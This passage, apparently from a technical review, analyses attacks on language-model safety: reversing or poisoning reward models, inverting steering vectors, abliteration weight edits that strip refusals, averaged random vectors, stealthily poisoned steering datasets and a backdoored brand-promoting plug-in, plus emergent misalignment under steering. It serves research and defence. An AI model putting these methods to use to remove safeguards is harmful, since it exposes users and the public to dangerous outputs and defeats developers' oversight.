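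Under the tilted distribution, such a small lead would have little effect. If an operator had chosen β so that the original 37-point lead had the same effect as the 2-point gap in the worked example, the poisoned model would raise compliance from the base model's 70% to about 73%. The attack would then be closer to removing the reward model than to reversing it. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so there the poisoned model could come close to a full reversal. Puri and Prakash tested neither case and did not train a language model on the altered rewards.

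They also fine-tuned the underlying language models on the same pairs. The Llama model's preference for harmful answers rose from 24.8% to at most 71.2%, well below the reward model's rate. This suggests that a reward model is easier to train to prefer harmful answers than a language model is, although the comparison is imperfect because they measured the language models' preferences by the probability assigned to each answer instead of by a score.

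Other attackers need to poison only a small share of the original training data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of two widely used preference datasets, and the resulting language models wrote about a chosen subject with a chosen sentiment. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which 0.5% of poisoned data planted a hidden trigger and flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated a model. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may have to add a large amount of poisoned data. These findings may differ partly because planting one trigger or opinion takes less poisoned data than redirecting a model's behaviour in general.

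The attacker must also have access to the data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which studies poisoned rewards for image generators, notes that companies gather preferences from many paid workers, but presents an attacker's access to those workers as an assumption.

Some poisoned models misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt, so ordinary testing can miss the fault. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes BadGPT, an attack in which a trigger makes the reward model give high scores to the wrong sentiment. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines five language models with such triggers trained into them, using the implicit reward, which is inferred from how alignment changed a model's output probabilities. Without a trigger, the implicit reward was higher for the harmful answer than for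 the harmless one on about 20% of prompts. With the right trigger, this rose to nearly 99%. The increase is less striking because Xie and colleagues drew the harmful answers from the same model under the same trigger, which makes a high implicit reward likely.

An attacker who runs the training can supply a different reward instead of poisoning the existing one. *HarmRLVR* (2025) does this by having another language model rate how harmful each answer is and training the target model to raise that rating. This replaces the reward but also changes the target's weights, so the attacker needs a copy of the model and the means to train it.

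### Reversing the reward during generation

Nobody appears to have tested reversing the reward model in a system whose only safety came from that reward, so the 94.5% in the worked example was calculated from the formula and chosen inputs, not measured. Removing the reward model needs no such test because, by definition, it leaves the base model.

Several studies come close to testing a reversed reward model. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, reverse a reward during decoding, but they infer it from an aligned model and attack models that already have safety training. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) also minimises a reward inferred from an aligned model. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) reports raising and lowering the toxicity of GPT-2, which had no safety training, but it describes its method as self-detoxification, so it does not test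 a reversed reward model.

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward that favoured wrong answers at a chosen rate. Their method uses a few examples with known correct answers to learn the reward's weight, which can be negative. They report that this calibration made the system more robust, but the task was multiple-choice science questions, where a mistake does no harm beyond giving a wrong answer.

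An attacker with a copy of the reward model may also exploit its errors without altering it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses controlled decoding to find good responses that a reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high. The search is meant for repairing the reward model, but an attacker could use it to find harmful answers that would score highly.

A simple, direct test would take a base model without safety training, run it with the reward on, off and reversed, and have people or a reliable judge rate the content of the answers instead of counting refusals.

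### Capping the reward

A defender can limit the damage from a bad reward by restricting its range. If the serving program clips every score to between −B and B, the scores of two responses can differ by at most 2B, so no reward model can change the odds between them by more than a factor of exp(2B/β) relative to the base model. With B and β both equal to 1, even a reward model that an attacker designed from scratch could not raise the base model's 70% above 94.5%.

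In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) restrict the reward to between 0 and B, which limits the change to exp(B/β). They cap the reward to prevent reward hacking, and prove that the cap also limits how far the steered model can drift from the base model. They show that the best reward within the cap gives the maximum score to responses above a certain quality and zero to the rest. An operator who uses this reward, or an attacker who reverses it, would use the whole permitted range.

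A cap also limits the defender. In the worked example, bringing compliance down to 1% takes a gap of 5.4, which a range of 2 cannot produce. A cap doesn't help if the reward model is removed, because it only limits movement away from the base model, which already complies 70% of the time. Caps are more useful on top of a weight-aligned model, where the same range would hold compliance to about 7%.

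The limit applies each time the program uses the reward, so small changes can accumulate if the program scores every token. A cap that lets the odds change by 10% per token can still allow a nearly 14,000-fold change (1.1¹⁰⁰) over 100 tokens. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so capping them does little there. The number of draws sets the limit, since selecting from n draws can make a response at most n times as likely.

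The cap helps only if the attacker can't change it. If an operator downloads a poisoned reward model, clipping in the operator's own software still works, because it happens after the reward model returns its score. An insider who can edit the settings could raise B, or divide β by ten, which has the same effect as multiplying the cap by ten. In a system like LARA, the program has to clip the final score, because even with separate caps on helpfulness and harm, the combined range grows with λ. Even a cap that nobody can edit doesn't stop inversion, since reversing the sign of a score between −B and B leaves it within the same limits.

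## What happens if a steering vector is reversed or replaced?

When an attacker reverses the sign of a steering vector, the model's internal state ends up 2α · v away from where the defender intended. For a reward model, the tilted distribution gives the exact effect of a sign reversal on the odds of each answer. Steering vectors have no comparable formula, because later layers transform the altered activations before the model produces probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which presents a way to build safety vectors, warns that reversing one may increase unsafe behaviour. The size of any increase has to be measured experimentally, and the clearest experiments are still those of Arditi and colleagues, who applied the same vector in both directions.

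### The refusal direction with both signs

Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of 13 chat models while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. The models began refusing requests they would normally answer. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

They then tried to suppress refusals of 100 harmful requests, in two ways. *Subtraction* moves every activation by the same amount, h′ = h − r, where r is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This is inversion of a refusal vector. *Directional ablation* takes away only as much of the direction as is present:

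h′ = h − r̂ (r̂ · h)

Here r̂ is r rescaled to length one, and the dot product r̂ · h measures how far h extends along r̂. Ablation removes something the model itself computed, so it goes further than switching off a defender's vector.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first of which measures refusal. A typical harmful request gives (4, 2) and a typical harmless one gives (1, 2), so r is (3, 0). Subtracting r moves the harmful request to (1, 2), where harmless requests normally lie, but it also moves the harmless request to (−2, 2), outside the range of activations the model normally produces. Ablation moves both requests to (0, 2), which is closer than (−2, 2) to the harmless request's original position.

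The results for Llama 3 8B are consistent with this. The last column gives the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text that the unmodified model wrote in response to ordinary instructions.

| Change to the model | Answers containing a refusal phrase | Answers judged unsafe | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3% | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 85% | 0.213 |
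| Subtraction | 1% | 84% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0% | 92% | 0.273 |

Reversing the vector suppressed refusals about as well as ablation did, but it more than doubled the loss. An intruder who reversed a vector on a company's server would therefore also change the answers ordinary customers get, and the company might notice.

The yoga example shows why a defender can't add r at full strength to every request. A practical defence would use a weaker vector, or steer only when a detector finds danger. But if an attacker reverses a vector that acts only on harmful requests, the program subtracts r where subtraction works well and leaves harmless requests alone, so the attacker gets the effect of inversion without its main side effect. This follows from the geometry, although Arditi and colleagues did not test it.

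Some prompts have a similar effect on the activations. Arditi and colleagues found a nonsensical string that made Qwen 1.8B comply with many harmful requests. Adding it to a request suppressed the refusal direction almost to the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length did not. They studied only one such string on one small model.

### How a steering change becomes a weight edit

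Someone who holds the model's weights can make either change permanent. Each component of a transformer multiplies its input t by a matrix of weights W and adds the result to the activation, so the activation is a running sum:

h = W₁t₁ + W₂t₂ + …

Removing a direction from a sum gives the same result as removing it from every term. Ablation is therefore equivalent to replacing each matrix with

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

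where r̂ᵀW measures how much the matrix writes along the refusal direction. The edited matrices can't write along that direction at all, so no program has to remove it during generation. Arditi and colleagues prove the equivalence for the case where ablation acts after every component. Practitioners call this edit *abliteration*. It needs no fine-tuning and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5 of computing.

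Adding a fixed vector is even easier to build in. Many components add a constant, called a bias, to their output, and

(Wt + b) + α · v = Wt + (b + α · v)

so steering every token by α · v is the same as changing the bias from b to b + α · v. Inversion changes it to b − α · v. Some architectures, including Llama's, omit this bias, and an attacker would have to add one. The trick also works only for a vector that is the same for every token, which rules out selective methods such as those of Herbster and colleagues. More elaborate edits can imitate some conditional steering, and *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) describes one that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

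For anyone with a full copy of the model, then, inference-time and weight-level attacks differ mainly in how the change is delivered. Verifying the weights file would detect an abliterated model but not a hostile vector. Building the change into the weights also solves the distribution problem of the Trojan Activation Attack, because the victim needs no special code to run the modified model.

Because the two forms are equivalent, test results for the edited models also apply to ablation during generation. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 more harmful requests, and the results depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation.

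| Edited model | Attack success with the default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. This wording can explain at most part of the difference, because giving Llama 2's prompt to Qwen 7B only reduced the success rate to 75.5%. Llama 2 also seems to follow system prompts more closely. Someone running their own copy would leave the prompt out, so the right-hand column applies to open-weight models. The left-hand column better reflects what an intruder could do with access to a company's steering but not its system prompt.

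The edit did little damage to the models' abilities. Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by less than 1% on average, with larger drops in two of the 13 models. But all 13 lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that chat models refuse to discuss.

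### Installing a different vector

In a substitution attack, the attacker chooses what the vector does. Wang and Shu tried to use their Trojan Activation Attack to make models less truthful, more toxic, more biased and more willing to help with harmful requests. They built each vector by averaging the difference between the target model's activations and those of a "teacher", usually a model without safety training. Adding a multiple of this vector moves the target toward the teacher's behaviour. The main tests used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna.

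| Measure | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | Vicuna before | Vicuna after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both truthful and informative | 65.5% | 55.3% | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Toxic responses to toxic prompts | 2.7% | 83.0% | 35.3% | 94.4% |
| Average sentiment toward groups, from −1 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% | 48.3% | 81.9% | 1.7% |

Toxicity changed the most, but this result overlaps heavily with the loss of refusals. In every condition Wang and Shu report, before and after the attack, the shares of toxic responses and refusals add up to between 96% and 100%. Their classifier therefore labelled almost everything that wasn't a refusal as toxic. The prompts were hostile statements about minority groups, so these labels may be accurate, but the figures don't show that the vector made the models' language any more toxic once they had stopped refusing.

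Truthfulness fell by only about 4 points on Vicuna and 10 on Llama 2. The evidence on bias is mixed. Wang and Shu's main measure is average sentiment, which can fall without any group being treated differently from another. Some gaps between groups did widen. For Llama 2, the difference in sentiment between the most and least favoured of five religions grew from about 0.21 to 0.41, but the larger change was that the model became more negative about all five. When Wang and Shu used multiple-choice prompts instead of open-ended ones, average sentiment barely moved for Llama 2 and rose for Vicuna.

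The prompt format affected the other results too. With multiple-choice prompts, Llama 2's refusal rate for harmful requests fell much further, to 23.1%, while Vicuna's rate of toxic responses rose only from 12.9% to 20.6%.

The refusal figures depend on matching phrases, and they probably overstate how much harm the attack enabled. By this measure, Wang and Shu's unsteered Llama 2 already failed to refuse about a quarter of harmful requests, whereas Arditi and colleagues recorded no successes when they put a different set of harmful requests to the same model directly. Wang and Shu acknowledge that the steered answers were often of little practical use. For example, when they asked for a program to write spam, the model produced a plainly poor one. The attack also had no clear advantage over the best prompt-based attack they compared it with, which cut refusals to 2% on Vicuna and 16% on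 Llama 2.

A substituted vector can also leave refusals intact and serve some other purpose. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, built a plug-in that its supplier would advertise as a safety tool. It really does strengthen refusals, but it also promotes a chosen brand when a user asks for shopping advice. The plug-in computes

h′ = h + α · (g · v_brand + (1 − g) · v_refusal)

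where g is a switch. A small network sets it to 1 for shopping questions and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two vectors acts at a time. In tests with five models and six brands, the manipulation succeeded up to 97.8% of the time, while the models still refused most harmful requests. A buyer who tested only whether the plug-in improved safety would be satisfied with it.

Unlike a plain steering vector, this plug-in needs its own network and code that runs throughout generation. Yan and colleagues argue that victims would run such code because the supply chain has few checks. They audited eight open-source steering libraries and found that files had no digital signatures or other verification, and that plug-ins could read and change activations anywhere in the model. Many of the files are also in a format that can execute arbitrary code when loaded. An attacker who can get a victim to load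 such a file could do far worse than make the model recommend a brand, so the steering attack's main advantage is that it is hard to notice.

### A vector of random numbers

An attacker or a careless operator may be able to weaken a model's refusals with a random vector. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the activations of open models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families and gave the models 100 harmful requests. The version presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference reports that this raised the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The 2025 draft gave a range of 2–27%, so its more detailed figures may also be too high.

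These rates are well below the 85% that Arditi and colleagues reached with ablation on Llama 3 8B, so a random vector is a weak attack on its own. But the finding shows that a corrupted or meaningless vector file can weaken a model's safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors made for benign purposes can do the same. Korznikov and colleagues' result is more convincing than a count of missing refusals would be, because they used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful and instructed it to count incoherent answers as safe.

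A random vector that worked on one request usually failed on others. Korznikov and colleagues got around this by averaging 20 random vectors that had each succeeded on the same request. The combined vector worked on many requests they had not used to build it. In the draft, it succeeded on average about four times as often as a random vector. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on one Falcon model. On Llama 3 70B it reached 50.4%, about double the rate for random vectors, but on one Qwen model it fell.

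Averaging may help because each successful vector contains a small shared component that weakens refusals, plus a lot of unrelated noise. Averaging 20 of them would keep the shared component and shrink the noise by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). Rescaling the average to the length of the original vectors would then make the shared component several times as strong.

An attacker can build this vector by adding vectors and reading the model's answers, without access to the weights or token probabilities. Of the attacks in this group, it is therefore the best suited to a hosted service with steering controls. Removing every feature with a dangerous label would not stop it, because random vectors have no labels. Limiting the strength of user-supplied vectors might help more, since the random vectors in these tests were large compared with the model's own activations.

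### Can steering cause broad misalignment?

The attacks so far mostly make a model answer requests it should refuse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described a different failure, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, including some about how it would use power. Researchers have since asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect without changing the weights.

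In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) found that steering vectors optimised for a narrow harmful task can cause broader misalignment, at least in one 14-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. Dunefsky made four vectors, each optimised to produce one piece of malicious code on a single example, and applied them while the model answered eight open-ended questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the steered model mentioned surveillance in 2 to 27 of 100 answers, depending on the vector, while the unsteered model never mentioned it.

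The vectors often caused refusals when used alone, so Dunefsky added a second vector to suppress the refusals. The second vector had much less effect by itself, which suggests that the malicious-code vectors caused most of the misalignment. Even so, many answers remained normal. Dunefsky also varied the strength of one vector on the question about ruling the world. As the strength rose, the answers became less coherent and their topic shifted from suppressing dissent toward hacking.

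Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, ran a larger study on six models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code and took the average difference between the activations of the copy and the original on the same prompts. They added this vector to the original model. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that got a harmful and coherent answer.

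| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

In all six models, steering did more damage than the fine-tuning it was derived from, and the same was true on a second set of harmful requests. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less stray computer code than those of the fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than fine-tuning.

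But part of the difference comes from amplification. Adding the average difference once roughly imitates the fine-tuned model, and adding a multiple of it goes further, as SafeDecoding does with its expert when α is above one. When Cao and colleagues varied the strength on Qwen 3.5 27B, the unamplified vector produced harmful answers to only 0.3% of requests. The rate peaked at 37.4% with moderate amplification and fell to zero at the highest strength, where the model was so incoherent that only 4 of its 313 answers made enough sense to count.

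"Misalignment" also means different things in the two studies. Dunefsky used open-ended questions that didn't ask for anything harmful, like those in the original research. Cao and colleagues measured compliance with plainly harmful requests. They note in their review of earlier work that emergent misalignment is distinct from an ordinary jailbreak, because an emergently misaligned model may still refuse such requests. Their main results are therefore strong evidence that a vector from one narrow subject can weaken refusals across many others, but weaker evidence that it gives the model generally bad aims.

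The damage depends on where the vector comes from. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so disturbing the activations or adding something about programming isn't enough to explain the damage.

The judge models are another source of uncertainty. Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Dunefsky used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, both old models by the standards of late 2026. Both studies filtered out incoherent answers, which removes the most obvious errors but doesn't establish that a harmful-sounding answer would help anyone do harm.

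### One refusal direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues described refusal as "mediated by a single direction". They showed that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in the models they tested, but later work challenges the idea that no other direction matters. The random vectors already cast doubt on that idea, because they sometimes break refusals even though a random vector overlaps very little with any particular refusal direction. In Llama 3 8B, each activation contains 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by about 1/64, or 1.6%.

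Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), used optimisation to search for other directions and found cones of them, meaning sets of directions that spread out from a point. Any direction within such a cone can control refusal. In a separate 2025 study, Zhao and colleagues (not the Zhao group behind the weak-to-strong attack) distinguished a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. According to *Minionese*, they showed that a jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

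Arditi and colleagues examined four models before safety training, when the models refused nothing, and found that harmful prompts already activated the "refusal" direction much as they did in the finished chat models. The direction may therefore be closer to a representation of harm, which safety training later connects to refusal. The researchers say it could stand for "harm" or "danger". They present their work as proof that a controlling direction exists and don't claim to have found the best one.

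*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to reconciling the two views. It compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and because the request is unclear. Each category has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the others. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, and finds that other features mainly affect how the model words its refusal.

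Reversing any vector that acts on the shared core will weaken many kinds of refusal at once, so the core matters more to an attacker than the number of directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that other refusal components remain after one direction is ablated, so ablation is less complete than the single-direction account implied. The separate representation of harm may be the most useful finding for a defender. If it remains intact when an attacker suppresses refusal, a monitor that reads it could still recognise a harmful request after the model has stopped refusing.

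## Can a steering vector that looks harmless weaken refusals?

Developers make many steering vectors for purposes unrelated to refusal, such as changing the format or tone of answers. These vectors can still weaken refusals, because a model represents format, tone and refusal in the same activation space, where their directions may overlap. A developer may do this by accident and never notice. An attacker can also do it deliberately, by making small changes to the example texts that someone else will use to compute a vector.

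### Accidental damage

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested whether steering vectors can weaken refusals by accident. They took nine behaviours from public datasets, including sycophancy, hallucination and a survival instinct, and computed a vector for each from pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer given. They then added and subtracted each vector at several strengths in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models received 100 harmful requests, either as written or with one of two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable sentence, and the other forbids apologies and words such as "cannot".

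Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The large changes came mostly with the jailbreaks. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, the rate typically moved by less than 15 points. But a vector for self-awareness, the paper's opening example, raised Qwen 14B's rate from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with one.

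A behaviour's name did not reliably predict how its vector affected refusals. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally weakened them, as might be expected of traits that make a model more agreeable. But vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems lowered the attack success rate. Reversing a vector's sign roughly reversed its effect, so a developer who subtracted the anti-LGBTQ vector to make a model less prejudiced could make it easier to jailbreak.

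### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain these results by how far each vector overlaps with the refusal direction. They measure the overlap by *cosine similarity*:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

v is the steering vector, r is the refusal direction, and |v| and |r| are their lengths. Their cosine similarity is 1 if v and r point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose again that each activation has two numbers and the first measures refusal, so r points along (1, 0). A formatting vector of (−1, 3) mostly changes the second number, but its cosine similarity with r is −0.32, so adding it also moves the model away from refusing.

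To test whether overlap predicts damage, they calculated each vector's effect as

effect = (ASR at strength +s − ASR at strength −s) / 2s

where ASR is the attack success rate. This gives the average number of points the rate rises for each unit of steering strength. For each model they then fitted a straight line, effect = a + b · cos(v, r), through the results for its vectors. The table shows how much of the variation between vectors the line accounts for, a statistic known as R².

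| Model | No jailbreak | Agreeable opening | Apologies forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% |

The paper's main claim, that overlap explains at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, comes from the middle column. In those five models, b was negative, so vectors pointing away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful. For Qwen 32B, b was about −193, so a cosine similarity of −0.1 goes with an extra 19 points of attack success per unit of strength. For Llama 2 7B, the same overlap goes with about 4 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity ignores length, so the larger models' lines could also be steeper because their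 vectors were longer.

These correlations are strong, but each is based on only nine points. To test for causation, the researchers removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction and steered the models again. This shrank the average change in attack success by only about 15–25% in the five larger models and 11% in the smallest. If overlap with that one direction were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated nearly all of the change. The researchers suggest that the rest of the vector may overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may rebuild the part they removed.

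Cosine similarity did much worse at predicting side effects in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). On behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another. One reason is that the cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order, whereas steering behaviour A may change behaviour B much more than steering B changes A. A vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal.

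It is hard to say how much the two papers' results conflict, because they studied different sets of models and Li and colleagues tested their fitted lines on the same vectors they had used to fit them. A strongly negative overlap is a reason to reject a vector or test it further, but an overlap near zero isn't evidence that the vector is safe, as Korznikov and colleagues' results with random vectors also suggest.

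### Vectors for compliance and JSON output

An attacker can sometimes benefit from a vector that an honest developer made and the attacker never touched. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a company might install to make its product more useful. The *compliance vector* is meant to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a willing reply. The *JSON vector* makes a model answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They built it from 400 instructions, with and without a request for JSON.

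Both vectors worked as intended, but they also made three older open models more likely to answer harmful requests, even without a jailbreak, in a test of 400 such requests. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. It also cut the model's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero, a very small benefit for such a large increase in harmful answers. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's attack success rate from 0% to 11.5% and the share of its answers that were valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

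Existing jailbreaks also worked better. The table shows results for three automated attacks on Llama 2 7B. CoP combines several persuasive strategies, PAIR repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's answers, and TAP explores many branching rewrites.

| Attack | Harmful requests tested | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 95% |
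| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |

The compliance result is the larger of the two but the less surprising. Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by finding a direction that separates refusals from willing replies and reversing it. This vector is close to an inverted refusal vector computed from harmless requests, so a developer should expect it to affect harmful requests too.

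The JSON vector is a better test of whether a vector made for a harmless purpose is harmless in effect, but the evidence that it reduces refusals is weaker. The 4-point increase in the PAIR test is two requests out of 50. On another set of harmful requests, one of the two judges found that the JSON vector reduced refusals by only 3 to 5 points in the three models, whereas the compliance vector cut Llama 3's refusals from 86% to 30%.

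Xiong and colleagues suggest that both vectors work by changing the first few words of the answer. These words usually determine whether a safety-trained model refuses, and once it has written "I'm sorry", it tends to continue the refusal. A vector that makes "Sure" or an opening bracket more likely leaves less probability for "I'm sorry", and the model then tends to continue the answer it has begun. Their measurements fit this account. Steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the first few tokens, and the difference then quickly shrank and levelled off. SafeDecoding relies on the same property to make refusal more likely, adjusting only the opening tokens.

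They also argue that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, about 61% of harmful requests crossed into the harmless region with the compliance vector and 58% with the JSON vector. These shares are nearly equal, but the two vectors had very different effects on Llama 3's refusals, so crossing into the harmless region can't explain much of the drop in refusals. The researchers also describe the map as only illustrative.

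### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Testing a steered model on harmful requests before release may not be enough to catch weakened refusals, as Goyal and Daumé show in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They tried five ways of steering models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they either included such refusals among the examples of behaviour to preserve or used a method designed to leave them alone.

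The table shows their results before and after steering with a vector computed from average differences. The last two columns are safety scores from a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher is safer.

| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
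| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

In three of the four models, a test with plain harmful requests would have found a change in safety of 4 points or less. With jailbreaks, safety fell by 15 to 28 points. The other four steering methods also reduced safety under jailbreaks in every model, though sometimes by much less. Scores in general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

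Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on where requests lie in activation space. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so its activations lie close to those of harmless requests. A vector designed to make the model answer requests in that region will also encourage it to answer the disguised ones. Including plain harmful requests when building the vector doesn't fix this, because their activations lie elsewhere.

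Developers can include jailbreaks in their tests, but a vector that passes may still fail against a new jailbreak. They may also be able to repair a vector that weakens refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to retrain a vector so that it preserves refusals and keeps its intended effect.

### Poisoning a shared dataset

Aidakhmetov and colleagues show that an attacker can cause this kind of damage deliberately and hide it. Their attacker publishes a vector with the example texts used to compute it and a genuine certificate linking the two. A user who recomputes the vector from those texts will get the same result, because the attack is in the texts themselves.

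The vector v is again a difference of averages, here between texts that ask for some trait, such as an answer in Spanish, and the same texts without that instruction. Let a be the anti-refusal direction, the refusal direction with its sign reversed. The attacker edits the texts to make cos(v, a) as large as possible.

Several constraints keep the edits inconspicuous. The attacker may change no more than five tokens in any text. Each replacement must come from a list of inoffensive English words and be close to the original word in the model's embedding space. The edited text must not become too improbable as English. The attacker also can't alter the instruction that defines the trait, so the dataset still appears to match its label.

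Most of the resulting edits replace a word with a near-synonym, such as "letter" with "message" or "short" with "concise". Some are odder, such as "recipe" with "receipt", but a reader might take these for careless writing. The researchers also had a language model screen the edited texts, and it flagged fewer than 2% of them.

They tested four traits (Spanish, French, lowercase letters and bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 pairs of texts for each. About 120 edits across the 40 texts, or 4–6% of the tokens the attacker could change, raised the vectors' similarity to the anti-refusal direction from near zero to between 0.22 and 0.59. The poisoned vectors had attack success rates of 20–55%. Clean vectors applied at the same strength stayed below 11% in seven of the eight cases, but the clean lowercase vector for Gemma reached 25%.

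The rates come from a majority vote of three language models told to mark incoherent answers as safe. In seven cases, the poisoned vector was between 4% shorter and 20% longer than the clean one, so the rates are mostly due to its change in direction, not to added length.

The attack did not weaken the advertised trait much. In six of the eight cases, the share of harmless requests answered with the trait changed by no more than 7 points. In the other two it rose by 8 and 11 points, so a user who tried the vector on ordinary questions might think it worked unusually well. Only Gemma's lowercase vector would have failed such a trial, because even the clean version produced lowercase answers just 14% of the time.

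Such small edits can have a large effect because the vector is an average and the attacker makes every edit push it the same way. Suppose each edit moves a text's activation by a distance d. With 20 texts of each kind, one edited text moves the vector by only d/20. But if the texts with the trait all move toward a, and the texts without it all move directly away, the 40 edits together move the vector by 2d. If the shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel and move the vector by only about 0.3d, with hardly any of that along a. The shift would still be 2d with 2,000 texts instead of 40, so a bigger dataset offers no protection if the attacker can edit all of it.

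The attacker needs the target model's weights, which rules out closed models, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. The attack is also weaker than what someone who controls the model can do, since Arditi and colleagues reached 85% on Llama 3 8B by removing the refusal direction. Its advantage is that an honest operator installs the vector voluntarily.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim runs could prepare a poisoned vector for each popular model. Yan and colleagues assume that the supplier of their brand-promoting plug-in would do this, shipping all the versions together and having the right one load automatically. That plug-in also strengthened refusals more than comparable honest plug-ins did, so it would score better than they would on the tests that would expose a poisoned vector.

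### Replacing whole examples

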